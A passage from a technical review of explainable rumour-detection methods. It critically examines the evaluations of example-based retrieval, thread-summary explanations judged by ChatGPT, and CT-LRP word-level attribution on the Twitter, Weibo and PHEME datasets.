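The team also removed edges only where the graph would stay connected. This is impossible in the Riverside graph, which has seven nodes, six edges and no loops, so removing any edge disconnects it. The same is true of every reply tree. The best correlations in the table therefore come from graphs with plenty of loops, and may not hold for a rumour that consists of one post and its replies.

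For the other two measures, the team compared random pieces of the social graph. This is a fairer test of unrelated graphs, though few of the pieces would have been rumours. A correlation of 0.8 means the slower measure accounts for about 64% of the variation in embedding similarity. That is probably enough to find roughly similar examples, but the top five could still differ from the five the slower measure would have chosen. Comparing the two lists directly would have shown whether they did.

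### Speed

The speed results are the most convincing in the paper. On a workstation with an eight-core processor and one consumer graphics card, the system always took less than a second to produce an explanation with 15 examples. Explanations with more examples took longer, but the time did not rise drastically between 5 and 25 examples. Comparing two rumours by their embeddings took a millisecond or less, which was 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than using the common-subgraph and Graphsim measures. At that ratio, a comparison that takes one millisecond with embeddings would take 10 to 100 seconds with the other measures, and the system may need thousands of comparisons for one explanation.

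Nguyen and colleagues also compared how long each method took to index a new rumour of 32 nodes, which means converting it into a searchable form. Their method took 20 to 23 milliseconds. CTIndex, which records the paths and cycles in a graph, took 79 milliseconds on Snopes but 1,326 on COVID-19. GGSX, which records only paths, took between 131 and 928 milliseconds. Sub2Vec, another embedding method, took about a second. The new method and CTIndex each stored a rumour in about a kilobyte, while GGSX needed up to 814 kilobytes.

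Some of this speed depends on first training the system's network on the whole social graph. The team timed this training on graphs of up to a million nodes, while the Anomaly collection has about 7.3 million. The larger rumours in the explanation test were also partly artificial, because the team padded real ones with dummy nodes that had random features until they reached 8, 16, 32 or 64 nodes. Such rumours are suitable for measuring time but would not be suitable for measuring quality.

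### When rumours change

The team simulated changing conditions by reordering the rumours so that their similarities followed either a normal (bell-shaped) or a skewed distribution. They also varied how fast rumours arrived, with the high rate five to ten times the low one. They compared three versions of the system. The first never updated its embeddings, the second updated them at fixed intervals and the third updated them whenever the drift test described earlier detected a change. For each version, they measured the classifier's F1 with seven examples, averaged over all the datasets and ten runs. The table gives the change in F1 compared with the first version under a normal distribution.

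| Distribution | Arrival rate | No updates | Updates at fixed intervals | Updates after detected drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Low | 0% | +45.32% | +67.95% |
| Normal | High | 0% | +45.04% | +67.95% |
| Skewed | Low | −23.25% | +33.98% | +61.79% |
| Skewed | High | −23.25% | +22.95% | +61.79% |

Updating the system helps, and it helps more when done in response to a change than at fixed intervals. Fixed intervals work worst when the distribution is skewed and rumours arrive quickly, presumably because more rumours pass through an outdated network before the next update. The drift test depends on the rumours rather than on elapsed time, which would explain why the arrival rate doesn't affect it.

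The large gains also start from a weak classifier. F1 can't exceed 1, so the version with no updates scored at most about 0.60 if the 67.95% improvement is relative, or 0.32 if it is in percentage points. Nguyen and colleagues do not print the underlying scores alongside the percentages.

Reordering old rumours is also a mild form of change, and the real collections offered harder tests. A team could train the system on Anomaly rumours from May to September 2017 and see what it retrieves for rumours about the Las Vegas shooting on 1 October. It could also train the system on pre-pandemic news and test it on the first claims about the virus. These tests would show what happens when no stored rumour closely resembles the new one.

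### Utility and the number of examples

The remaining tests score explanations with the utility formula itself. The formula gives higher scores to examples that resemble the new rumour and, depending on the version, to examples that differ from one another or involve many types of node. With five examples, the greedy algorithm scored less than 30% of the maximum, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that it is hard to give a good explanation with so few.

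That conclusion depends on what the maximum is. It is probably the highest score anywhere in the test, from a much larger set. It can't be the best possible score for five examples, because the greedy algorithm guarantees at least 63% of that. Under the conditions of that guarantee, each added example contributes no more than the one before. If the largest set had 25 examples, as in the speed test, the first five must therefore supply at least a fifth of the total. A score between 20% and 30% would then show only that the later examples added nearly as much to the score as the early ones, not whether five examples are enough for a reader.

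Under the same conditions, adding an example never lowers the utility, so twenty-five examples score at least as well as five, even if the reader stops after the third. The team lists conciseness as one of its aims, but it is not part of the formula, so the operator has to impose it by choosing k.

The score also rose with the size of the rumour, and greedy selection already exceeded 60% for rumours of three nodes. The team attributes the rise to the method returning larger examples for larger rumours. In the version of the formula that counts node types, a larger example is more likely to include every type and so to score well, but it may also be harder to read.

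### The sixteenfold gain

In their conclusion, Nguyen and colleagues write that their approach yields much higher accumulated utility, "up to a factor of 16, than baseline techniques". The experiment behind this number measured how utility grew over time. The team fed rumours into the system one by one, explained each using earlier ones, and also explained some randomly chosen older rumours. On Snopes, once half the rumours had arrived, the utility of the greedy algorithm's explanations had increased 16-fold since the start of the stream. On Anomaly, it had increased more than 20-fold.

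The experiment compared the team's own selection algorithms with one another, and its description mentions no outside method. The number also doesn't fit the conclusion, because 16 can't be the largest advantage over a baseline if the Anomaly result is more than 20. The paper's introduction matches the experiment more closely, since it links the gain to a large number of rumours streaming into the system.

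Utility can grow this much without any improvement in the algorithm, simply because the store holds more rumours to choose from. Suppose the operator wants ten examples, but early in the stream the store holds only one usable rumour, with a similarity of 0.5. Ignoring the penalty for repetition, the content-based utility is 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the system later finds ten rumours, each with a similarity of 0.8, the utility rises to 2 × 10 × 0.8 = 16. Any sensible retrieval method would benefit from the larger store in the same way.

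In practice, the curve means that a newly installed system will explain rumours poorly until its store of past cases fills up. Nguyen and colleagues never report how many rumours were covered, meaning they had at least one past case above the similarity threshold, or what threshold they used. A high total could come from a few popular kinds of rumour with dozens of close matches, while unusual ones had none.

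### Why a high utility score can't show usefulness

A system that selects examples to maximise a formula will tend to score well on that formula, whatever it is. For instance, if the utility of an explanation were defined as the total age of its examples, a system that always retrieved the oldest rumours in the store would get the highest possible score, but nobody would think that this made it helpful. Nguyen and colleagues' formula is far more sensible, but their test also scores a system on the formula it uses to select examples.

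The test would also give a better explanation a lower score if the formula left out what made it better. For the Riverside post, a reader might learn most from an old warning about contaminated water that looked just as alarming and turned out to be true. But the system never retrieves posts that the detector cleared, and the formula has no term for contrast between verdicts. A rival system that showed this warning would score lower on utility than one that showed five more debunked scares.

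An outside standard would avoid the circularity. *That is a Known Lie* (2020) describes one for a related task, also built from Snopes. The researchers collected tweets linked in Snopes articles, checked by hand which ones made the claim being fact-checked, and paired 1,000 of them with the matching claim. A retrieval system has to find the right claim among 10,396, and its designers can't improve its score by redefining what counts as right. This collection would not settle whether the reservoir scare is a good example for Riverside, because it tests whether a system finds the same claim, not a similar one. But researchers could build a comparable collection by asking fact-checkers which past cases they would want to see beside a new rumour.

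### The case for the proxy tests

Tests like these are worth running before involving people, because experiments with readers are slow and expensive, and recruiting fact-checkers would be wasteful if the system took a minute to respond or retrieved irrelevant cases. The speed and correlation tests rule out both failures, at least for graphs like those in the tests. Readers are also unlikely to learn much from examples that contain no information about whether something is a rumour. The classifier test could rule out this failure too, but only if it included the comparison with random examples.

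Nguyen and colleagues also point out that people in different fields want different things from an explanation. A fixed formula at least makes the trade-off explicit, and an operator can adjust it. It is also a good way to compare algorithms that pursue the same goal. If swapping examples in and out gives nearly the same utility as starting from scratch, an engineer can reasonably swap them to save computing time.

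All of this supports utility as an engineering tool. Supporting it as a measure of usefulness would take evidence that people judge rumours better, or work faster, when they see examples with higher utility. The team's conclusion that users "would receive more information" depends on this, but the team didn't test it and lists studying user feedback on utility as future work.

The team did not test faithfulness either, and concedes that the examples may have played no part in the prediction. The high F1 scores don't show faithfulness, because they come from a new classifier built to use the examples, which the original detector never saw. The team does not name the detector that supplied the rumours in its tests. A small change would have made the experiment more informative. The team could have trained the new classifier to predict the detector's verdicts, including its mistakes, and checked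 whether the examples helped. If they did, they would contain at least some information about how the detector behaves, though not about why.

### Later tests

No independent team appears to have repeated these experiments. The closest to a re-test is later work on fraud by Nguyen and colleagues, which shares four of its six authors with the rumour paper. Its published highlights list three datasets, five simulated models and nine baselines, and report that the method selects explanations four times faster than the baselines, with "up to 26× higher utility". The speed-up matches the one in the rumour paper, which suggests that the method's efficiency carries over to other graphs. The utility figure has the same weakness as before, because the method again seems to be scored on the quantity it maximises.

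The Snopes data and much of the other data are public, so an outside team could try to replicate the tests. But it would have to guess the similarity threshold and the weights in the utility formula, and these determine which examples a reader sees.

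## Explaining a verdict by summarising the replies

An explanation can also come from the thread itself, so the system doesn't need a store of past rumours. *Generating Zero-shot Abstractive Explanations for Rumour Verification* (Bilal, Nakov and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step system. A graph neural network labels a thread true, false or unverified. An attribution method then scores how much each post contributed to that label, and a summariser turns the highest-scoring posts into a few sentences. For the Riverside post, a reader might learn that most users doubt the claim and are asking for a source. "Zero-shot" means that the summariser was never trained on example explanations, because nobody has written any for PHEME, the collection of Twitter threads the team used.

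The summary is based on posts that the attribution method rates as important to the detector. It is therefore more likely to be faithful than a list of similar past rumours, but the summariser can still omit or distort what the detector relied on.

### The detector behind the explanations

The detector gives each post a sentence embedding, then passes messages in both directions along the thread that links the source post to its replies. A separate model estimates the stance of each reply. The team tested the detector on five news events, each time training it on the other four.

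The detector's F1 score, averaged over the three labels, is 0.434. This equals the best earlier system the team compared it with, but it is still low. Without the stance model, the score drops to 0.405. *ISBC* (2026), a paper on text embeddings, counts 1,008 true, 393 false and 571 unverified rumours for the same five events. With that mix, a detector that picked labels at random would score about 0.32. Many of the explanations therefore justify a wrong verdict. On the Ferguson threads, nearly all of which are unverified, the detector scored only 0.208.

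Replies may contain too little information. *A Generative-AI-Driven Claim Retrieval System* (2025) tested language models on different data with three similar labels. One of them, Mistral Large, scored 0.27 when given only the post and 0.63 when also given related fact-checks. Bilal and colleagues' summaries draw only on the thread, so they can't provide outside evidence of this kind.

### Integrated gradients

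A simple way to score a post's relevance is to measure the gradient, which is how fast the detector's output changes when the post's embedding changes very slightly. This fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose a toy detector's "false" score equals a reply's doubt value up to 1, then stays at 1 for any higher value. A reply with a doubt value of 2 raises the score from 0 to 1, but changing that reply slightly makes no difference, so its gradient is zero and it looks irrelevant.

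Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solves this problem by starting from a baseline, an input that carries no information. It moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input and averages the gradient along the way:

score = (real value − baseline value) × average gradient along the line

In the toy case, the baseline is 0. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. The reply's score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole rise in the detector's output. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the scores always add up to the difference between the detector's outputs for the real input and the baseline.

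Bilal and colleagues score every number in a post's embedding this way and add the results to get one score for the post. A positive score means the post counted towards the detector's verdict, and a negative score means it counted against it.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are parts of the input. The method adds the parts one at a time and records how much each one changes the output. A part's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders in which the parts can be added.

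Integrated gradients and Shapley values can disagree even when both work correctly. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and colleagues, the detector's "false" score is the smaller of two doubt values, 1 for reply A and 3 for reply C, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients gives A all the credit, because A's value is always the smaller on the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each reply half, because whichever reply is added first changes nothing and the second raises the score to 1. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer, so an explanation that highlights only reply A and one that highlights both could be equally defensible.

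The methods differ far more in speed. For a thread of 15 posts, integrated gradients took 0.5 seconds on average and Shapley values took 2,011 seconds, or more than half an hour. At those rates, explaining 1,200 such threads one after another would take ten minutes with integrated gradients and about four weeks with Shapley values.

Exact Shapley values take exponential time, because the number of possible combinations doubles with each extra player. In practice, programs sample some of the orders in which players can be added, which *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022) describes as a linear-time approximation. But each order requires one run of the detector per player, while integrated gradients needs only 20 to 300 runs in total. Bilal and colleagues' formula gives each number in each embedding its own score, so a short thread can have thousands of players. Treating each post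 as one player should be much faster, since a 15-post thread would have only 15 players. The reported speed gap may therefore be due as much to this choice of players as to Shapley values themselves.

### From thread to summary: the Ottawa shooting

The summariser uses only posts with positive scores. Bilal and colleagues tried summarising the top quarter of these posts, the top half and all of them. The top quarter accounted for 75% of the total importance and the top half for 93%.

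The summariser is BART, a language model that the team had trained further on summaries of opinions in groups of tweets. Its summaries always give the main story first and the majority opinion second. When the main story is a rumour, the summary may therefore begin by repeating a falsehood as fact. Majority opinion is also weak evidence early in a rumour's spread.

In the paper's main example, a tweet about the 2014 Ottawa shooting reports that a Canadian soldier has died, a parliamentary guard is wounded and Parliament Hill is still in lockdown. The detector labelled the tweet unverified. The table shows six possible explanations and the verdict ChatGPT inferred from each in the team's test.

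| Explanation | Content | Inferred verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring reply | A call for revenge on Muslims | None |
| Reply closest in meaning to the claim | The claim again, almost word for word | True |
| Summary of top quarter | Most users think the media wrongly reported the lockdown, and that it was a ploy against Muslims | False |
| Summary of top half | Most users are sceptical, and some ask where the confirmation is | Unverified |
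| Summary of all positive posts | Most users ask about the gunman, and many joke, for instance that the soldier isn't dead | Unverified |
| General-purpose summary of whole thread | The claim, then "confirmations are coming in", then doubt that the soldier is dead | Unverified |

The top-half summary is the easiest to use because it gives a clear reason to wait for confirmation. But the general-purpose summary led to the same verdict without using any scores from the detector, and the top-quarter summary led to a different one even though it used the posts the detector supposedly relied on most.

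The highest-scoring reply contains no information about the soldier. But if its score is right, a hateful post strongly influenced a verdict about an unrelated fact, which is important for an engineer to know. The top-half summary omits this.

The summariser also receives the posts as one long text, with no record of who replied to whom. Reply C in the Riverside thread answers reply A's request for a source with the claim that the water company's tests are normal. Without that link, a summary could present the request as unanswered. Yang and colleagues address this in their own detector by adding a note before each post that names the post it answers. *ThreadSumm* (2026) describes a summariser designed for nested threads.

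### The informativeness test

Bilal and colleagues call an explanation informative if someone can infer a verdict from it. The idea comes from *Generating Fact Checking Explanations* (2020), in which Atanasova and colleagues tested explanations of political fact-checks on people. Each participant read a claim with an explanation and decided whether the claim was true or false, or whether the explanation was insufficient. Even when journalists had written the explanation, two participants reading it gave different answers 47% of the time, and both chose the correct one 40% of the time.

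Bilal and colleagues replaced the participants with ChatGPT, using a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5. ChatGPT read the claim and the explanation, and chose between true, false, unverified and irrelevant. Its prompt included ten worked examples. They compared its choice with the detector's verdict, whereas Atanasova and colleagues had compared people's answers with the fact-checkers' verdict.

An explanation can count as informative without being good. Under the instructions, ChatGPT had to answer "true" if the explanation contained evidence for the claim or merely showed users believing it. For the Riverside post, "most users believe this and are buying bottled water" would count as informative, though it is a poor reason to believe the water is poisoned.

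The team tested 1,233 threads, leaving out short ones and those with little text. The last column below is calculated from the published figures and does not appear in the paper. "IG" stands for integrated gradients.

| Explanation | Uninformative | Points to another verdict | Matches the detector | Matches, as a share of informative ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring reply (IG) | 67% | 21% | 11% | 35% |
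| Highest-scoring reply (Shapley) | 65% | 22% | 12% | 36% |
| Reply closest to the claim | 31% | 44% | 25% | 36% |
| Summary of top quarter (IG) | 24% | 47% | 30% | 39% |
| Summary of top half (IG) | 22% | 46% | 30% | 40% |
| Summary of all positive posts (IG) | 25% | 49% | 27% | 35% |
| General-purpose summary | 39% | 38% | 23% | 37% |

The top-half summary did best. (Its three published figures add up to 99%, so one of them is slightly wrong. The paper's text gives 77% as informative, which would make 23% uninformative.) Summaries made with Shapley values did about as well as those made with integrated gradients, even though Shapley values took an extra half-hour per thread.

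The summaries are clearly more informative than single replies. The paper reports that 77% of summaries were informative, against 49% of single replies, but the 49% averages four very different alternatives. The reply closest to the claim is informative 69% of the time, often because it just repeats the claim. The highest-scoring replies do badly mainly because many don't address whether the claim is true. This was the case for 64% of those that ChatGPT found uninformative.

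The match with the detector is much less impressive. About 40% of informative top-half summaries led ChatGPT to the detector's verdict, while picking one of the three labels at random would match 33% of the time. Chance agreement could be higher, at about 38%, if the detector's verdicts and ChatGPT's answers both followed the mix of labels in PHEME but were otherwise unrelated. Bilal and colleagues do not report how often the detector or ChatGPT chose each label in this test, so readers cannot tell whether 40% is better than chance.

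The general-purpose summary uses nothing from the detector, yet 37% of its informative versions match the detector's verdict. With roughly 950 informative summaries in one group and 750 in the other, a gap of two or three percentage points could easily be due to chance. Selecting posts by their scores does seem to produce more informative summaries, but the evidence that it makes an informative summary more likely to agree with the detector is weak.

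### Whether a matching verdict shows faithfulness

Bilal and colleagues call a summary faithful if the verdict ChatGPT infers from it matches the detector's, and unfaithful if it points to another verdict. They cite *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which sets out the assumptions behind common tests of faithfulness. One of these implies that an explanation is unfaithful if it leads to a different decision from the model's. This justifies counting a mismatch against an explanation, but not treating a match as evidence that the detector used the reasons given.

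If the detector had relied on the age of the Riverside account, reporting that most users deny the claim would match a "false" verdict but give the wrong reason for it. A system could get a perfect score by writing "users deny this" under every false verdict and similar stock phrases under the other two verdicts.

Even a mismatch can be misleading. Suppose the detector had learned that worried replies usually follow false rumours, and labelled the post false because of reply B, whose writer promises to warn the neighbours. An accurate summary would mention the promise, and ChatGPT would probably take it as a sign that people believe the claim. The test would then call the summary unfaithful, even though it included the reply that decided the verdict. This problem may affect the highest-scoring replies most. They are the detector's top-ranked evidence, unsummarised, and they have the lowest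 "faithful" score in the table.

Jacovi and Goldberg would also object to using a language model as the judge. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation measure only its plausibility, or how convincing it is, because people who already understood the model being explained wouldn't need the explanation. A language model standing in for people has the same limitation. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst outcome, for example when a court judge relies on one to assess whether a defendant will reoffend.

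Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, tested directly whether measures of this kind can detect a false reason. They altered what a language model treated as true, so that two versions gave the same answer for different reasons. For example, one version might treat the singer Rihanna as a researcher and the other might treat her as a lawyer, so both would deny that she is a singer. For the first version, a good measure should score the "researcher" explanation above the "lawyer" one. A measure based on predicting the model's answer did so for only 1% of fact-checking pairs with one model and 8% with another, where guessing would get 50%. These figures are so far below 50% because a tie counts as a failure, and two explanations that support the same answer will usually tie. Bilal and colleagues' test also uses only the label, so it should have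 the same weakness.

The test also lacks a control in which ChatGPT is given the claim without any explanation. PHEME's events were famous and happened years before ChatGPT's release, so its training data may have included what happened in Ottawa. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, where they used language models to predict the output of text classifiers, such as one that labels film reviews positive or negative. Explanations usually improved the predictions only slightly, because the models mostly solved the classification task themselves.

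Poché and colleagues then hid the names of the labels to force the models to use the explanations. The best-scoring "explanation" now just revealed which label was which and contained no information about how the classifier worked. They recommend including a deliberately empty explanation like this as a comparison, and testing more cases where the classifier is wrong. The second suggestion would be easy to apply to PHEME. When the detector is right, a summary can match its verdict just because the replies point to the truth, but that is a harder way to explain a match when the verdict is wrong.

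Explanations sometimes do well in tests with a proper control. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) compares predictions made with and without an explanation, and finds that language models' explanations of their own answers help to predict the models' behaviour. But those models were explaining their own answers, whereas a summariser describes a separate detector.

### How reliable the judge was

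Bilal and colleagues checked ChatGPT's evaluations against those of two computer science doctoral students, who used the same instructions to evaluate explanations for 50 threads. The second row of the table covers only explanations that both ChatGPT and the students considered informative.

| | Two people | People and ChatGPT | People and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the explanation informative? | 82% | 69% | 63% |
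| If so, which verdict does it support? | 88% | 68% | 80% |

The main test needs both answers to be right. By the counts in the paper's appendix, ChatGPT gave the same complete answer as a person in 327 of 600 comparisons, or about 55%. This assumes that a printed count of 169 should be 269, as the other totals require. That many errors could hide a real link between the summaries and the detector, or make the match look better than it is.

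ChatGPT's most common verdict error was to answer "unverified" when a person answered "true", which happened in 58 of the 85 disagreements in the appendix. One claim was that a sixth hostage had escaped from the café in the Sydney siege. A reply mentioned a television report that the escape had agitated the hostage-taker. The person inferred from this that the escape had happened, but ChatGPT did not.

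GPT-4 was better at choosing a verdict but much stricter about what counted as informative. It rated 190 of the 600 informative, compared with 350 for the people and 376 for ChatGPT. Changing the judge could therefore halve a system's informativeness score, so the 77% figure means little unless the reader knows which judge gave it.

Models have improved a great deal since 2023. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) asked several recent models, including GPT-5.2, whether sources supported a claim. They agreed with one human annotator in 80% to 90% of cases, about as often as two people agreed with each other (88%). But that question is simpler than inferring one of three verdicts from a crowd's reactions. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three model judges ranked the systems in the same order but gave different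 absolute scores, and their scores correlated only weakly with people's (0.16 to 0.33). If the same holds for rumours, the finding that summaries beat single replies is more reliable than any of the percentages.

### Newer ways to write and check explanations

More recent systems often use a language model to produce the verdict and explanation together. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested such explanations, which typically have more than ten steps, by removing one step at a time and measuring how confident a model remained in the verdict. Even when the verdict was correct, about 43% of the steps made the model less confident in it. Only 13% of the explanations could be cut to four or fewer steps and still support the verdict almost as well. Models trained to reason at length wrote more steps and were more likely to call claims fake, apparently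 because one suspicious step was enough to change the verdict.

Wang and colleagues used these measurements to select better training examples for small models, which raised those models' accuracy by about 23%. The confidence scores seem to come from a small model that was given explanations written by larger models. The scores show which steps help the small model reach the verdict, but not which steps the larger models relied on.

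In Yang and colleagues' system, a language model explains the stance of each reply, and the detector takes these explanations as part of its input. The explanations can therefore affect the verdict, unlike a summary written afterwards. They could still explain the verdict poorly, because the detector may give them little weight.

Newer checks also cover more than the label. *Same Verdict, Different Readers* (2026) adapts explanations to different audiences and uses a model to compare each one with the evidence, flagging lost uncertainty, unsupported statements and misattributed sources. A check like this could catch a summary that repeats an unconfirmed death as fact.

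The most relevant design for Bilal and colleagues' system comes from *NotAI.AI* (2026), which describes a tool that detects AI-written text and, like their system, turns attribution scores into prose. Its developers checked 500 of the explanations against the scores, using both fixed rules and two model judges. According to the rule-based checks, the explanations covered 98% of the supplied evidence on average and never reversed the direction of a feature's effect. Similar checks on a rumour summary would show whether the text reflects the posts with the highest scores, including the hateful reply in the Ottawa thread, but not whether those scores are right.

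## Finding the posts and words that drove a verdict

A score for a whole post doesn't show which part of it mattered. If a detector labels the Riverside claim false mainly because of reply C, an engineer can't tell whether the detector relied on the word "normal" or on the mention of the water company. *Contrastive Token-level Explanations for Graph-based Rumour Detection* (Chin and Lee, 2025) describes CT-LRP, which traces a verdict back to individual words. *Rumor Detection with Diverse Counterfactual Evidence* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that instead searches for groups of posts whose removal would change the verdict.

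### Passing relevance back from the verdict

CT-LRP extends layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers first developed for image classifiers. A neural network computes its output in layers, and each unit in a layer combines numbers from the layer before. LRP starts with the score for one label and works backwards, dividing each unit's relevance among its inputs:

relevance passed to an input = (input's contribution ÷ total of all contributions) × unit's relevance

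An input's contribution is its value multiplied by the weight of its connection to the unit. A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

Suppose a unit in the Riverside detector has a relevance of 2 for the label "false", and receives 3 from reply C and 1 from reply A. Reply C gets three-quarters of the relevance, or 1.5, and reply A gets 0.5. If reply A had contributed −1 instead, the contributions would total 2, so reply C would get 3 and reply A would get −1. A negative score means the reply counted against the label. Like integrated gradients, LRP divides the detector's output among its inputs, but it needs only one backward pass for each label.

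CT-LRP then divides each post's relevance among its words. In Chin and Lee's main experiments, a post's embedding is the average of its word vectors, which come from a multilingual version of the language model BERT. (BERT splits some words into pieces, and CT-LRP scores each piece.) CT-LRP handles the numbers in the vectors one at a time, then adds up each word's shares. Suppose reply C reads "tests are normal", and the first numbers in its three word vectors are 1, 0 and 5. "Normal" supplies five-sixths of the total, so it should get 1.25 of the reply's relevance of 1.5, and "tests" the other 0.25.

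The formula in the paper gives a different answer because it divides each word's value by the average, 2, instead of the total, 6. "Normal" then gets 3.75, and the words together get 4.5, three times the relevance of the whole reply. The order of words within a post is still correct, but their relevance is multiplied by the number of words in the post, which is 3 for a three-word post and 30 for a 30-word post. If the code follows the printed formula, a ranking of words across the whole thread will favour long posts.

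BERT computes each word's vector from the whole post, so the vector for "poisoned" differs between "the water is poisoned" and "the water is not poisoned". With simple averaging, CT-LRP stops at these vectors and treats each one as the word itself, so it could highlight "poisoned" when the detector was responding to "not".

### Filtering out words that support several verdicts

Some words raise the scores of several labels. For example, "water" might raise the Riverside detector's scores for both "false" and "unverified". Highlighting it would then not explain why the detector chose "false". The "contrastive" part of CT-LRP is meant to remove such words.

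CT-LRP first scores each word for every label and discards words whose score for the predicted label is zero or negative. If a remaining word also has a positive score for another label, CT-LRP deletes the word's vector, recalculates the post's average and reruns the detector. It keeps the word only if the deletion lowers the predicted label's score more than any other label's. For example, if the predicted label is "false" and deleting "hiding" lowers the score for "false" by 0.5 and the score for "unverified" by 0.3, CT-LRP keeps "hiding". It discards "water" if deleting that word lowers the same two scores by 0.1 and 0.4.

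Chin and Lee call the method efficient because it needs a single backward pass per label, but it also needs a separate run of the detector for every word that supports more than one label. The average Twitter15 thread has 223 posts, which would come to over 3,000 words if each post had 15. A long thread could therefore require hundreds or thousands of runs.

### Fidelity and sparsity

Chin and Lee evaluate explanations by fidelity and sparsity. They count a part of the input as marked if its score is above 0.01. Fidelity is the share of threads in which removing the marked parts changes the verdict, and sparsity is the share of the input left unmarked. They also multiply the two, because a method could get high fidelity by marking nearly everything, or high sparsity by marking nothing.

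Suppose a method explains ten threads of 100 words each and marks 20 words in every thread. Its sparsity is 0.8. If removing those words changes six of the ten verdicts, its fidelity is 0.6 and its combined score is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. A method that marked 60 words per thread and changed nine verdicts would have a fidelity of 0.9 and a sparsity of 0.4, for a lower combined score of 0.36.

The main results use a variation on this test. The tester removes the highest-scoring parts until reaching a set level of sparsity, repeats this at several levels and averages the results. The paper describes a sparsity of 0.8 as removing words until 20% remain, but by its own definition, 80% should remain. The team probably followed the definition, because fidelity fell as sparsity rose, as expected if higher sparsity meant removing fewer words.

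### Results for three detectors

Chin and Lee tested CT-LRP on three graph-based detectors. BiGCN passes messages down the thread from the source post and, separately, up from the replies. EBGCN does the same but also learns how strong each link should be. ClaHi-GAT ignores the direction of links and uses attention to learn how much weight to give each neighbour. Their Twitter dataset combines Twitter15 and Twitter16.

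The table shows each detector's accuracy, followed by the fidelity of four explanation methods. Word-level LRP is CT-LRP without the filter, post-level LRP scores whole posts but not the words in them, and Grad-CAM is an older method that scores posts using gradients.

| Collection | Detector | Accuracy | CT-LRP | Word-level LRP | Post-level LRP | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | BiGCN | 0.750 | 0.488 | 0.526 | 0.081 | 0.116 |
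| Twitter | EBGCN | 0.756 | 0.674 | 0.380 | 0.026 | 0.041 |
| Twitter | ClaHi-GAT | 0.677 | 0.555 | 0.546 | 0.038 | 0.120 |
| Weibo | BiGCN | 0.933 | 0.473 | 0.440 | 0.035 | 0.084 |
| Weibo | EBGCN | 0.928 | 0.461 | 0.461 | 0.036 | 0.025 |
| Weibo | ClaHi-GAT | 0.929 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.018 | 0.105 |
| PHEME | BiGCN | 0.416 | 0.361 | 0.166 | 0.010 | 0.003 |
| PHEME | EBGCN | 0.423 | 0.111 | 0.088 | 0.017 | 0.014 |
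| PHEME | ClaHi-GAT | 0.423 | 0.482 | 0.449 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

Removing words changes far more verdicts than removing posts. In relative terms, the gap is widest for ClaHi-GAT on PHEME, where CT-LRP has a fidelity of 0.482 and post-level LRP has 0.001. (The paper gives the variation in the 0.482 across test folds as zero, which is odd, because each fold was a different news event.)

The filter's benefit is much less consistent. Chin and Lee report that it raises fidelity by 25.77% on average, but most of that gain comes from two of the nine cases, EBGCN on Twitter and BiGCN on PHEME. The median gain is about 7%. The filter did not change fidelity for EBGCN on Weibo and lowered it for BiGCN on Twitter.

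CT-LRP left between 50% and 86% of words unmarked, but that still leaves many marked in a long thread. For ClaHi-GAT on Twitter, its sparsity was 0.743, so it would mark about 860 words in a 3,345-word thread. Another method, contrastive excitation backpropagation, had a perfect sparsity of 1.000 for ClaHi-GAT on all three collections, but only because it marked almost nothing, and its fidelity was 0.000.

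One of the combined scores appears to be a misprint. For word-level LRP with EBGCN on Weibo, the paper lists 0.083, but multiplying the fidelity of 0.461 by the sparsity of 0.497 gives 0.229. The corrected score almost equals CT-LRP's 0.230, whereas the printed one makes CT-LRP look nearly three times as good. The error doesn't seem to have affected the paper's claim that CT-LRP improves the combined score by 66.98% on average, since the average is about 67% with 0.229 and about 86% with 0.083.

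### Why removing words is not like removing posts

The gap between word-level and post-level fidelity may be weaker evidence than it seems that detectors rely on particular words, because the two tests change the input in different ways. To see how much this can matter, suppose a toy detector gives every word a score, averages the scores and answers "false" if the average is above zero. A thread has two posts, each with one word that scores 3 and one that scores −2, so the average is 0.5 and the verdict is "false".

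Removing half of the words, starting with the most relevant, deletes both 3s, so the average falls to −2 and the verdict changes. Removing half of the posts leaves one post with an average of 0.5, so the verdict stays the same. Fidelity is 1 for words and 0 for posts, even though the detector and the amount of text removed are the same. Word removal can take out everything that favours a verdict and leave everything that opposes it. Chin and Lee explain their results in a similar way, saying that removing a whole post affects the scores of all labels more evenly.

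The fidelity test also resembles the filter CT-LRP uses to select shared words. The filter deletes shared words and checks how far the predicted label's score drops, and the test then deletes the selected words and checks whether the label changes. Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, show that this kind of match can decide which explanation looks better. They studied edges rather than words, and compared two ways of removing an edge. One deletes the edge and recalculates the network's weights, while the other keeps the edge but blocks the message it carries. For example, if a node averages messages from three neighbours, deleting two of the edges raises the remaining message's weight from 1/3 to 1, while blocking the two messages leaves it at 1/3.

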